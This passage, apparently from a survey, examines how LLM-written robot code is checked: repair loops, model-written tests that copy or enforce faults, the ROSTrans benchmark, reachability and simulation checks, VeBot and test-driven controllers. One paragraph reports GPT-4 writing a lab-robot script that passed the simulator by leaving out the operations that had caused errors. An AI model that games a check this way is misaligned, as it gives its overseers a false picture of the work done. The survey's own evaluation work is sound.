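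Ying and colleagues gave their models much more than an error message. After a failure, the robot stopped and returned to its starting position, and a person extracted the failed code. The new prompt contained the original instruction, the worked examples, the failed code and a list of the four failure types (Nonsense, Disorder, Infeasible and Badpose), with a description and a remedy for each. The researchers told the model that the code had failed in one of these ways and asked for a new version.

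In the example from the rubbish task, the model repairs a Disorder failure that would not have raised an exception. In the new plan, the robot moves to the bin before opening the gripper.

The method raised the average success rate on every task, by up to 35%, in simulation and on a real arm, using only the shortest instructions and a single round of repair. The researchers had supplied most of the diagnosis by examining thousands of trials to draw up the list, but the model still had to decide which of the four types applied.

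Part of the gain may also come from having a second attempt, since programs in the original experiment, which served as the baseline, had only one. On the rubbish task, an independent second attempt alone would have raised the average success rate from 50% to about 70%. The real benefit of trying again was probably smaller, because Ying and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little between attempts.

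A wrong diagnosis can do considerable damage. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs. The prompt correctly explained the fault in one condition and confidently attributed it to an unrelated part of the program in another. The table shows how many of the resulting programs passed all their tests.

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
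|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 518 | 459 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 485 | 323 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 484 | 353 |
| GLM-5 | 466 | 302 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 397 | 313 |

The correct diagnoses are a high standard for comparison, because their author could see a working solution. For the three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen), a wrong diagnosis was worse than none. When asked separately, the models mostly recognised the wrong diagnoses as wrong, but they often followed them when repairing the code. The models did little or no reasoning before answering, so models that reason for longer might follow wrong diagnoses less often.

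In one of the faulty programs, which traces a path through a grid, the programmer had misspelled the function name `to_back` as `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis attributed the failure to the code for turning right. Following this diagnosis, a model rewrote that code but left the misspelling, and 93 of the 99 tests then ended in an error. Python's own error message would have included the name of the missing function.

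Wrong diagnoses do more harm when they are repeated. Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that had become worse after a wrong diagnosis and gave the models new wrong diagnoses for up to five rounds. They then let the models try to repair the programs for five more rounds, using failed tests and no outside diagnosis. Most of the programs still failed. The researchers attribute these failures to the damaged starting code, but they had selected the problems because the models handled them badly, so some may have been harder to begin with. A loop can limit such damage by keeping every earlier version and going back when a repair makes the program worse, provided its tests can distinguish the better version.

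## Functional tests and what they compare the code with

A loop that reacts only to exceptions accepts any program that runs without raising one. A functional test can catch more errors, but it needs an expected result, and in LARG² the language model that wrote the code also supplies that result.

### When a test exposes a fault

A test exposes a fault only if four conditions hold:

1. The faulty line runs.
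2. It puts the program in a different state from the one correct code would produce.
3. The difference reaches an output that the test examines.
4. The oracle can tell the wrong output from a right one.

The LARG² function for "20 cm to the left of its initial position" wrongly fixes x at 0.2 and subtracts 0.2 from the cube's y instead of adding it. Any test that calls the function runs the faulty line, but the fixed x is correct if the cube in the test starts at x = 0.2. The returned y is always wrong by 40 cm, but a test that checks only the height of the goal will miss this. A test that checks y will also miss it if the expected value is the cube's y minus 0.2.

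Whether the faulty line runs at all matters most in programs with branches, such as the one that invites Alice to lunch.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. For a faulty program $f$, a correct program $p$ and a test $t$, their definitions are

$$\text{triggered}(f,t) \iff \text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{output}(p,t)$$

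$$\text{detected}(f,t) \iff \text{triggered}(f,t) \ \text{and} \ \text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{oracle}(t)$$

Here $\text{oracle}(t)$ is the expected output written into the test. Better inputs can trigger more faults, but a triggered fault still goes undetected if the expected output is wrong in the same way as the program's output.

### Four assertions about the right edge

The faulty "right edge" function takes no input and always returns the same point on the left. A single call runs all its code and triggers the fault, so the choice of inputs doesn't matter. Everything depends on the assertions:

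```python
goal = generate_goal_pose()                     # (0.35, 0.40, 0.82)
x, y, z = goal

assert goal.shape == (3,)                       # shape: passes
assert 0 <= x <= 0.70 and -0.4 <= y <= 0.4      # table bounds: passes
assert abs(z - 0.82) < 0.001                    # height: passes
assert y < 0                                    # side: fails
```

The assertions about shape, bounds and height would be the same if the user had asked for the left edge. Only the assertion `y < 0` encodes what "right" means in this coordinate frame.

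General assertions can also reject correct code. One of the 32 tasks in LARG² is to push the cube off the table, and a correct goal for that task fails the bounds assertion.

The side assertion is too loose, since y = −0.01 passes and is almost in the middle of the table. Tightening it means deciding what counts as the edge. The range in the prompt ends at −0.4, but the table is 1 m wide, so a cube flush with the edge would have its centre at −0.475. gpt-3.5-turbo used −0.35 for the top right corner, and Perez and colleagues accepted that. An assertion that y must equal −0.4 would reject both −0.475 and −0.35, while `y <= -0.35` would accept them.

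*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) makes the same point about sorting. A test should check that the items are in order and that none is missing. If it also requires a particular order among tied items, it can reject a program that meets every stated requirement.

### The test that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote

Once a function runs without an exception, LARG² asks the model to add functional tests to it. The request includes the function's code and two rules: tests should check only whether a reward is positive or negative, and they should compare success values with 1 or 0. One version of the request also describes the task, the table and the robot's position.

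Perez and colleagues published one of the resulting tests, for a reward function that should bring a cube to the top right corner. The test has three cases with three cubes each, and every cube has the same value for x and y.

| Comment in the test | x and y of the three cubes | z | Expected rewards | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
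| Far from the target | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.4871, −0.5831, −0.7031 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Close to the target | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 1, 1, 1 |

Like the target discussed earlier, all nine cubes are more than half a metre below the tabletop. During training, the fixed part of the reward code resets the simulation when a cube falls more than 4 cm below its starting height, so the test covers only positions that would end a training episode.

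The model also did not follow the rule about signs and wrote exact rewards. It compared them using PyTorch's `allclose`, which by default allows a difference of only about 0.000005 when the expected reward is −0.4871. A reward function that returned −0.4872 would fail.

The expected rewards don't fit the task either. If the target is (0.95, 0.95, 0.15), the "far" cubes are 64, 49 and 35 cm away, and the closest one has the lowest expected reward. A penalty for the gripper's distance from the cube could explain that order but not the first case, where the rewards should then differ too, but the expected reward is 0 for all three cubes. Lifting the cubes 10 cm away from the target raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.15.

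The success values imply a very generous definition of the corner. A cube 23 cm from the target must count as a success and one 35 cm away as a failure. In another printed reward function, the bonus for reaching the goal starts at 4 cm. A function with a 4 cm success threshold would be stricter and more useful but would fail this test.

Such a test can pass wrong code because the model can copy the target from the function. The reward function in the request has no input for the goal, so it has to set the target itself. Suppose it mistakenly uses the top left corner. A test based on the code would put a cube there, expect success and get it. If someone then corrected the function, the same test would fail.

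Checking only signs, as the request specified, would have avoided the exact values but not the copied target. It is also a weak check, because the request counts 0 as both positive and negative, so a function that always returns 0 passes every time. A sign check can also reject good code. The printed reward function for "close to the robot arm" adds only zero or positive terms, so a lifted cube far from its goal still earns a positive reward. A better test would be whether a lifted cube earns more near the goal than farther away, which is what reinforcement learning needs from the function.

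### The results of LARG²

In LARG², 28 of the 32 goal functions (87.5%) passed the validation test, but the compliance table marks 30 as valid, all except "left side of the table" and "very close to the robotic arm". If both figures describe the same functions, at least two functions with valid goals failed the test.

The table covers only the location of the goal. "Rotate a cube upside-down" counts as valid, although the printed goal functions return only three coordinates per cube, which can't express a rotation. If the function for this task has the same form, a policy could be scored as successful without turning the cube.

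The experiment with generated reward functions separates the two questions more clearly. Perez and colleagues used functional tests to check whether the generated goals for nine tasks matched the instructions, and found that three did not. They describe this test as a filter before training, but they trained policies for all nine tasks and scored each policy by how often it brought the cube to the *generated* goal.

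Their chart's scale runs from 94% to 100%, which implies that every policy succeeded at least 94% of the time, including the three with mismatched goals. Those three policies reliably did something other than what the instruction asked. If we count them as failures and accept the other six goals as correct, the average success rate over the nine tasks drops to between 63% and 67%.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

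*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and classifies oracles by what could justify their verdicts, which might be a written specification, a separate implementation, a person's judgement or the code under test. An oracle based on the code under test can catch later changes to that code, but not a fault that is already there. Just over half of the studies used oracles that reach a verdict without any specification.

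A test can therefore do worse than miss a fault. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) sort tests into four categories by running each on a faulty program and on its corrected version. The table applies their categories to the "right edge" function.

| Assertion | Faulty version (y = 0.4) | Corrected version (y = −0.4) | Category |
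|---|---|---|---|
| The goal has three coordinates | passes | passes | weak |
| y is negative | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| y is greater than 0.35 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| z equals 0.15 | fails | fails | invalid |

To find out how common each category is, Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 past changes to three large Python projects and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed lines, seeing only the faulty version and the code from before the change.

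| Project | Fault-revealing | Fault-enforcing | Weak | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 2.6% | 16.9% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 2.4% | 8.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 4.8% | 16.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises this error. Anyone who repairs the function will see the test fail and may conclude that the repair broke something.

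The experiment was likely to produce this result, because the model revised each test for up to six turns until it passed on the faulty code. This is normal for regression tests, which are meant to detect later changes. The fault-revealing tests are those the model never got to pass, and a normal system would have discarded them. LARG² instead uses its test to filter code, so a fault-enforcing test would accept the wrong function and reject the right one.

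Tests intended to find faults are also less effective when the model writing them is given the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write Python programs and kept only those that ran normally but gave wrong answers. These faults closely resemble silent errors in robot code. The same models then wrote tests. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. This is a stricter definition than Hamidi and colleagues used, under which a test that rejects every output would count as detecting every fault it triggered.

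Tests that the models wrote from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults. Tests they wrote in a conversation that already contained the faulty code detected about 14%. Giving a model both the description and the code, as LARG² does, lowered detection by about 13 percentage points compared with the description alone. Giving it only the code lowered detection by just another 2 points, so the models evidently relied on the code when they had it.

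Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't solve the problem, and writing more tests didn't either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the programs' lines, so faulty lines that never ran explain little of the difference.

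Hamidi and colleagues found an even larger gap between triggering and detecting. They selected 6,066 hard-to-trigger faults and chose sets of model-written tests that covered as much of each program as possible. These sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. Showing the model the test inputs and the task description, but not the code, improved detection by only about 6.6 percentage points on average. The rates are low partly because the researchers excluded tens of thousands of easier faults.

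In a correction loop, tests of this kind add little. In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini solve 164 Java exercises and used hidden tests to measure the gain from each kind of feedback. Compilation error reports raised the share of correct programs from 71.7% to 76.4%, and example tests supplied with the exercises raised it to 79.5%. Tests written by the model added about one more point. When one of those tests failed, the model could change the code, the test or both. Tests from EvoSuite, a conventional tool that records what the code currently does, added almost nothing.

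Models can write much better tests when they have good information from outside the code. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. But the models were given context such as bug reports and the changes that fixed the bugs, while people had written the existing tests for general use without that context. The result shows that a model can turn a known fault into a test, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. In a small pilot study, *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026), models wrote oracles from written requirements without seeing the code. The oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the programs.

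None of these experiments used robot code, and most of the models were small ones from 2025 and 2026. The results still suggest an easy way to improve LARG² by giving the model the instruction and the coordinate frame, but not the function, when it writes the test. This would prevent it from copying a wrong target from the function. But a model that misread the axis labels when writing the function could misread them again when writing the test.

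### Wrong code that passes existing tests

Tests written by people can also miss faults if they were written for a different purpose. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes to open-source C programs. They ran the projects' own tests on the results and then inspected every change by hand.

For the video software FFmpeg, GPT-4o's code passed all 56 test suites that the researchers ran, but they judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct (13.3%). At least 46 of the 56 passes were therefore for incorrect code. In eight of the 75 cases, the model had changed nothing.

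Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing tests cover only behaviour that already worked, so the program passes them whether or not the bug is fixed. The same thing can happen when a model edits a working robot program. If the tests check only that the robot picks up the cube, and the user asks for a different destination, a program that still takes the cube to the old one will pass.

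### ROSTrans: tests that the candidate cannot influence

Functional tests work much better when they are independent of the code being tested and someone has confirmed that their results depend on the right part of the program. In *ROSTrans*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with such tests for robot software.

The Robot Operating System (ROS) lets separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages and request services from one another. Its second version, ROS2, changed how nodes communicate, so developers have to rewrite software made for ROS1. Zhao and colleagues collected 108 such migration tasks, most of them from 70 public code repositories. They removed important parts of the ROS1 code and left comments describing what each part should do. A model must fill the gaps and return complete ROS2 files.

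Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was not one of the six models under evaluation, helped write a reference solution and a set of tests for each task. The researchers ran both in a container, an isolated copy of the required software, and returned errors to Claude for up to three rounds of repair. Like the test in LARG², these tests were written largely by a language model. But Zhao and colleagues finalized them before any of the six models wrote its code, so those models' mistakes could not affect the expected results.

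To score a candidate, the system copies the reference package and replaces only the files that the task covers. It keeps the original tests and build settings, even if the candidate includes new versions of them. The candidate passes only if it builds and every test runs and succeeds.

The benchmark has 976 test functions, with a median of six per task. In 78.7% of the tasks, the tests start the node as a separate process. The tests might then send the node messages, call its services or change its settings, and compare the response with specific expected content, which checks more than whether the node started.

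Each of the six models attempted every task five times. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@1, at 10.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 10.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest, at 5.7%. The table shows what happened to the 3,237 attempts with a result.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 254 | 7.8% |
| Built, then failed at runtime | 1,828 | 56.5% |
| Failed to build | 844 | 26.1% |
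| Required files missing from the answer | 273 | 8.4% |
| Time-outs and faults in the test system | 38 | 1.2% |

A check that stopped once the program had built would have accepted the 1,828 programs that failed at runtime. Not all of these contained semantic errors. In 483, Python couldn't find a module, and another 167 had import or syntax errors. Python has no compilation step that could stop such programs earlier, but a loop that reacts to exceptions would have caught these errors as soon as it ran the code. In 1,034 cases, or 32.0% of all attempts, the program failed an assertion because its behaviour didn't match the expected result. A test can catch these failures only if it specifies that result.

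One of them was in a program that queries a music inventory. The ROS1 version requests a list of albums and then requests the titles on each album. The model's version used valid ROS2 functions but made only one request. The test caught this because it checked the sequence of requests as well as the printed output, much as RoboEval checks a robot's route as well as its final answer.

### Can the ROSTrans tests reject correct programs?

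Low scores could also mean that the tests are too strict. The models failed all 300 attempts at tasks in which one node requests a service from another. To check that these tasks were solvable, a researcher solved two of them by hand without looking at the reference solution, and both programs passed the first time.

Because the build settings are fixed, a program may fail to build even if its code is correct. Of the programs that failed to build, 74.3% stopped because a header file or message package was missing. Many still used ROS1 packages, which is a mistake when ROS2 has dropped or renamed them. But `cv_bridge`, one of the packages that Zhao and colleagues list, also exists for ROS2. A program that uses it might work in a package that declares it as a dependency, but the candidate cannot add that declaration.

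Zhao and colleagues reply that models can solve about half the tasks under the same settings once they receive feedback. The settings therefore do not make those tasks impossible, but this result leaves open how many of the rejected programs would have worked under different settings.

### Repair and the tests behind the score

In a smaller experiment, the models received feedback from running their code and had up to three rounds to repair it. The table shows the cumulative number of tasks solved, out of 108.

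| Model | First attempt | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (11.1%) | 32 (29.6%) | 44 (40.7%) | 53 (49.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 (11.1%) | 31 (28.7%) | 41 (38.0%) | 51 (47.2%) |

Nearly all the improvement must come from the feedback rather than the extra attempts. With five independent attempts per task and no feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 13.0% of the tasks at least once, and GPT-5.5 solved 16.7%. With feedback, a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, rose from 7 solved tasks to 28, and most of the gain came in the first round.

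Zhao and colleagues do not say whether that feedback included results from the tests that decided the score, and they mention no separate tests held back for the final evaluation. If the models did see those results, the 49.1% measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 could pass tests after seeing their results. Some of the programs that passed might still fail on a message or setting that the tests don't include. Ravi and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their model one set of tests and scoring it with another.

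This matters less for a robot's owner than for a ranking of models, because a program that now returns the right message has improved, whatever prompted the change. But the repaired program needs a new test to provide independent evidence that it works.

### What a do-nothing stub can reveal

Zhao and colleagues also checked their tests by replacing the code that a model was supposed to write with a *stub*, a placeholder that does nothing. The stub failed the tests, as it should, in 94 of the 108 tasks. It passed in the other 14, about one in eight, so the researchers strengthened those tests until it failed them too.

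They then ran every reference solution through the scoring system, and all 108 passed. When they replaced the target files with non-functional content, 103 of the 108 tasks failed. They don't explain the other five. This gap is small but awkward, because the highest pass@1 on the benchmark corresponds to about 12 tasks.

A stub is also an easy fault to detect. If we replace the body of the "right edge" function with a stub, the function returns nothing, and even the assertion about shape fails. The shape assertion is therefore adequate by this standard, even though it still passes when the function returns a goal on the left edge.

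A more demanding check would insert smaller faults, such as a reversed sign, a swapped pair of axes or a missing 20 cm, and see whether the tests fail. Testers call this *mutation testing*. Changing −0.4 to 0.4 in a correct "right edge" function would expose the weakness of a test that checks only shape, bounds and height, because the test would still pass. The stub check in ROSTrans is the crudest form of the method, so it shows that the tests depend on the missing code but not how accurately they distinguish correct code from faulty code.

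The reference solutions have a similar limitation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped write both the solutions and the tests, so the same misunderstanding of the original program could appear in both, and the faulty solution would still pass. Zhao and colleagues compared a sample of the solutions with the ROS1 code by hand, which reduces this risk for the tasks in the sample.

The tests also check only the software that connects the robot's parts. No task moves a physical robot or measures how accurately an arm follows a path, and the tasks use a simulator only when a node needs one to start. A test can confirm that a node sent the expected coordinates to the arm, but it can't show whether the arm reached them or whether the cube was still in the gripper.

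## Checks that use knowledge from outside the generated code

Before the robot moves, engineers can check generated code against facts that neither the code nor the model supplied, such as the arm's joint limits, a map of the building and a company's rules for its programs. For example, they can often determine whether an arm can reach its target. These checks can expose many faulty programs, but a faulty program still passes if its mistake conflicts with none of the facts.

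### Inverse kinematics and collisions

An inverse kinematics check needs the target pose of the hand, the arm's dimensions and joint limits and, for most solvers, a set of joint angles to start from. The solver in *Lang2Manip* repeatedly adjusts the angles to bring the hand closer to the target pose. If it finds no usable angles, for example because of a joint limit, the software reports the failure to the language model, which has to change the plan. Such a search can miss a solution that exists, because the outcome depends on the starting angles, so a failure report doesn't prove that the pose is unreachable.

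Nor does a solution for one pose guarantee that the arm can get there. *Optimizing Robotic Placement via Grasp-Dependent Feasibility Prediction* (2025) gives each planned movement two separate labels:

- $y_{IK} = 1$ if joint angles exist for every waypoint and the arm stays within its joint limits between them. This label ignores collisions.
- $y_{COL} = 1$ if the robot hits neither itself nor its surroundings, and the object it carries hits nothing either.

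An arm that can reach every waypoint but knocks over a bottle on the way gets a 1 and a 0.

Some checks cover only selected moments. *CoTAMP* (2026) plans the movements of two four-legged robots and the boxes they push. At each boundary between steps, its software checks that all feet rest on a support and that nothing collides. It checks the motion between boundaries later, when it generates that motion.

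The contents of a failure report also matter. CoTAMP returns the failed checks with pictures of the faulty scenes. The software in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) runs the best-ranked movement that the robot can perform, or returns the reasons for rejection if the robot can perform none of them. In *ModuLoop* (Yoon, Lee and Sim, 2026), GPT-4o proposed positions for an arm to visit while calibrating a camera. Inverse kinematics removed the impossible ones, and a simulator labelled the rest as reachable, colliding or unreachable. The next prompt included these labels.

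Yoon and colleagues also compared three ways of finding which positions an arm can reach. Calculation from the arm's dimensions and joint limits was 56.67% accurate, adding a check on the real arm raised this to 83.33%, and simulation reached 100%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 30 positions, and the perfect score means less if the simulator was also used to decide which positions counted as reachable. Still, the calculation's low accuracy shows that a formula for reach can be a poor substitute for a model of the arm and its surroundings.

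### Reachable but wrong

None of these checks uses the instruction, so the goal function that returns the left edge for "right edge" still passes if the arm can reach the left edge safely.

*The Law of Task-Achieving Body Motion* (Huerkamp, Dech and Beetz, 2026) splits success into three conditions. *CanPerform* requires that the robot can make the movement within its limits and without hitting itself. *Causes* requires that the movement produces the predicted result under a stated model of physics, and *SatisfiesRequest* requires that this result is what the person wanted. A robot that pulls on a latched drawer may meet only *CanPerform*. A robot that opens the wrong drawer meets *CanPerform* and *Causes*, but not *SatisfiesRequest*.

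To check a request automatically, someone has to define its terms. Huerkamp and colleagues count a drawer as open when it is at 90% or more of its range. A person who wanted the drawer open by a hand's width would need a different rule.

*SHRIMP* (2026) describes software that calculates where the robot and every object will be at each step, then checks whether the gripper is close enough to the object named in the grasp command. This catches a grasp in the wrong place but misses cases where the language model named the wrong object in the plan, because the check passes if the gripper is close enough to that object.

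A detailed simulator can reveal physical errors that a reach check misses. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, had a language model write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots, and ran them in ABB's own simulator. One program moved boxes with a suction cup. It released each box with the tool 40 mm above the top of a 100 mm box, and then used the same height for a 200 mm box:

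$$200 - (100 + 40) = 60 \text{ mm}$$

The tool was therefore inside the taller box, 60 mm below its top. All the targets were reachable and the code was valid, but the box did not come off the tool. The system detected this by checking, after the program switched off the suction, whether the box had stopped moving with the tool and was close to its expected place on the pallet. Raising the release height by 100 mm fixed the error.

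A harder task, stacking 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid, took several corrections. Two attempts failed because some targets were out of reach. Another placed six boxes before a wrist joint exceeded its range. The model could use the controller's error log, joint readings, signals and object positions to revise the program, and the final version placed all 14. Zhou and colleagues had prepared the simulated work cell, its tools and its signals, and a person confirmed the final results. They tested only a few tasks in one cell, so their study shows how such errors can be detected but doesn't establish how often this happens.

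### Robo-Instruct: a world built while the program runs

A prepared simulation works for one factory cell, but it is less practical for the thousands of invented household and office tasks that Hu and colleagues needed to train small models to write robot programs. Their 5,000 examples mention about 1,000 different objects and 1,000 different places.

Robo-Instruct runs each program in a simulator that starts with only the robot's position and adds facts as the program calls its primitives. If the program calls `pick("apple")`, the simulator records that an apple is an object. A later call to `go_to("apple")` contradicts this, because a robot can only drive to a place, so the simulator rejects the program. If the program calls `is_in_room("apple")`, the simulator picks an answer at random and uses the same answer from then on.

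The most interesting published example concerns a robot that tidies toys into the living room. A program with this fault might look like this:

```python
for room in other_rooms:
    go_to(room)
    if is_in_room("toy"):
        pick("toy")
        go_to("living room")
        if not is_in_room("toy"):
            place("toy")
```

Suppose there is a toy in every other room and none in the living room.

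| Room visited | What happens in the living room | In the gripper afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | No toy there, so the robot puts its toy down | nothing |
| Second | A toy is there, so the robot keeps its toy | a toy |
| Third | The robot never gets there, because `pick` fails | a toy |

The program looks sensible, and a test with only two other rooms would not expose the fault from this starting point. The simulator finds the fault because it keeps track of both the toy in the living room and the toy in the gripper.

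Hu and colleagues ran each program 100 times with different random answers, compared with five times in the RoboEval retry experiment. The extra runs make rare errors much easier to find, but an error that appears in one world out of 50 still has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of not appearing in any run.

The same method can cover other physical limits. In one example, a gripper can turn only 30° either way, and the simulator rejects a program that turns it by 30° three times in the same direction, because no starting angle would allow all three turns.

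### What training on checked programs improved

Without retries, about 51% of the generated programs contained errors that the simulator could detect. Hu and colleagues allowed up to three retries per instruction, then trained small models on the programs that passed. They also had a language model rewrite each instruction to match its program more closely.

The table shows how each step affected the smallest Code Llama's results on the RoboEval tasks. The last column covers programs that were incorrect but did not stop with an error.

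| Training data | Correct | Stopped with an error | Ran but did the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39.3% | 38.3% | 22.4% |
| Generated programs, unchecked | 52.7% | 20.9% | 26.4% |
| Instructions with no runnable program removed | 57.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| The same, with programs checked | 63.9% | 14.1% | 22.0% |
| The same, with instructions rewritten instead | 59.8% | 23.4% | 16.8% |
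| Programs checked and instructions rewritten | 66.0% | 17.1% | 16.9% |

Checking the programs in the simulator lowered the share that stopped with an error by 9 percentage points but did not lower the share that silently did the wrong thing. Rewriting the instructions showed the opposite pattern. This is expected, since the simulator contains information about grippers and rooms but not about what the person wanted. However, the results come from one model, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

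Across four small models, the full method raised the share of correct programs by an average of 19.9 percentage points over the untrained versions, and by 9.7 points over versions trained on unchecked programs.

Rewriting the instruction to fit the program works for training data, where nobody needs that particular task done, but a robot's owner needs the original request carried out. The invented world is also limited in everyday use because a call to `go_to("kitchen")` creates a kitchen. A program that sends the robot back to a made-up kitchen therefore passes, although RoboEval's fixed list of rooms would expose the error.

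### VeBot: a restricted language and a partial map

VeBot works with the robot's actual surroundings, as far as its sensors have mapped them. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, designed it for a mobile robot with an arm. The model writes in a small language made up mostly of commands such as these:

```
slam;
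goto 1, 4, 90;
grasp "remote";
```

The command `slam` starts the software that builds a map and locates the robot on it. `goto` takes two coordinates and a direction to face. *An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, 2025) describes an earlier framework that also combined a small robot language with a compiler that returns errors to the model.

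VeBot's compiler checks spelling and grammar, then whether each variable exists, whether each value has the right type and range, and whether required commands come first. For example, it rejects a `goto` that comes before `slam` and a negative distance for `backward`. Nie and colleagues call the checks after grammar "semantic", but these checks compare commands only with the rules of the language. The compiler reports the line and cause of every error it finds in one pass, so the model can repair several at once.

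The next stage compares each command with the current map and the robot's state. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the command is safe, VeBot adds it to the code that the robot will run.
- If the command would cause a collision or exceed the arm's reach, VeBot returns the reason to the model.
- If the target is in an unmapped area, VeBot sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map. The robot looks around, and the check resumes with the updated map.

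VeBot also pauses at a condition that it can't evaluate yet, such as whether a bottle is in view. It therefore checks a program one section at a time, before the robot runs that section. VeBot doesn't need to be given a complete map, but an obstacle that moves after the check can still cause a collision. Nie and colleagues leave changing environments to future work.

On 35 simulated tasks, VeBot succeeded more than 88% of the time with each of five language models. Code as Policies and ProgPrompt stayed below 60%, as did a version of Code as Policies that returned Python's error messages to the model. The table shows the results of 15 tasks on a real robot.

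| Language model | Code as Policies | With error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20% | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Qwen-14B | 27% | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33% | 40% | 47% | 87% |
| Qwen-32B | 33% | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 47% | 53% | 93% |

Plain Code as Policies had one attempt, while the other methods had up to five rounds of repair. VeBot needed fewer than two rounds on average. It differs from the other methods in its language, error reports and use of the map, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

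A bigger caveat is that VeBot's evaluation counts a task as successful if the code runs without program errors or runtime failures. One group of tasks uses vague requests such as "I am thirsty", and a robot that responded by fetching the television remote without hitting anything would count as successful. The scores show that VeBot prevents crashes and collisions, but they don't measure how often the robot did what the person wanted.

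A model can satisfy such a check by leaving out the difficult part of the job. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system in which GPT-4 wrote programs for a laboratory robot and received error messages from the manufacturer's simulator. For one long procedure, GPT-4 produced a script that ran without errors because it avoided the operations that had caused earlier errors.

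### Controllers developed against PyTest suites

Outcome tests can close this gap if someone specifies the outcome in numbers. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) uses such tests for robots that drive to a goal around fixed obstacles. One language model writes the controller. Tests defined by the user then run in PyTest, a standard Python testing tool, and a second model uses the failures to edit the code. If one edit isn't enough, the second model adds rules to the prompt and the first model writes a new controller.

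The tests cover three levels. Some inspect the program's text, for example for banned libraries. Others check individual components, for example whether the planned path is connected and avoids obstacles. The rest run the whole controller on a two-dimensional map, where the robot must cover at least 30% of the distance to the goal within 400 steps and come within 20 pixels of it within 2,500 steps, without a collision.

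In one run, the robot started 222 pixels from the goal, and GPT-5.2's first controller got it no closer than 103 pixels. After an edit, the controller got it no closer than 200. The repair model then added several rules to the prompt, including one requiring the robot to try a different manoeuvre after 25 steps without progress. The next controller's only violations were of rules about the code itself, and one more edit fixed them.

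Tripathi and colleagues ran the process five times per model, with a limit of 20 iterations. An iteration could include a new controller and an edit. The table shows how many iterations it took for all five runs to produce a controller that passed.

| Model writing the controller | Two-dimensional map | Three-dimensional simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
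| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 7 |

On the two-dimensional map, Sonnet 4.5 passed on the first attempt in three of five runs, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in two, and the older GPT models in none.

The finished controller runs without a language model, so no new generated code can introduce errors during use. Tripathi and colleagues tested it only in simulation, though they call it ready to deploy. Their three-dimensional controller takes the robot's exact position from the simulator and the obstacles from the file that defines the simulated world. A real robot would have to estimate both from its sensors. The tests also use the same fixed world the model wrote the controller for, so they don't show what happens if someone moves an obstacle.

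Unlike VeBot's checks, these tests catch a robot that drives to the wrong place, because the user enters the goal as coordinates. If the user enters the wrong coordinates, a controller that drives there still passes.

### A validator for small edits to industrial programs

Rules can check almost everything when the tasks are narrow enough. In *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked with AKE Technologies, which builds production systems and often adapts old RAPID programs to new projects. They had Llama 3.1 70B edit existing movement routines in three ways: changing an argument such as the speed, adding a movement at an offset from a given position, or reversing the whole routine.

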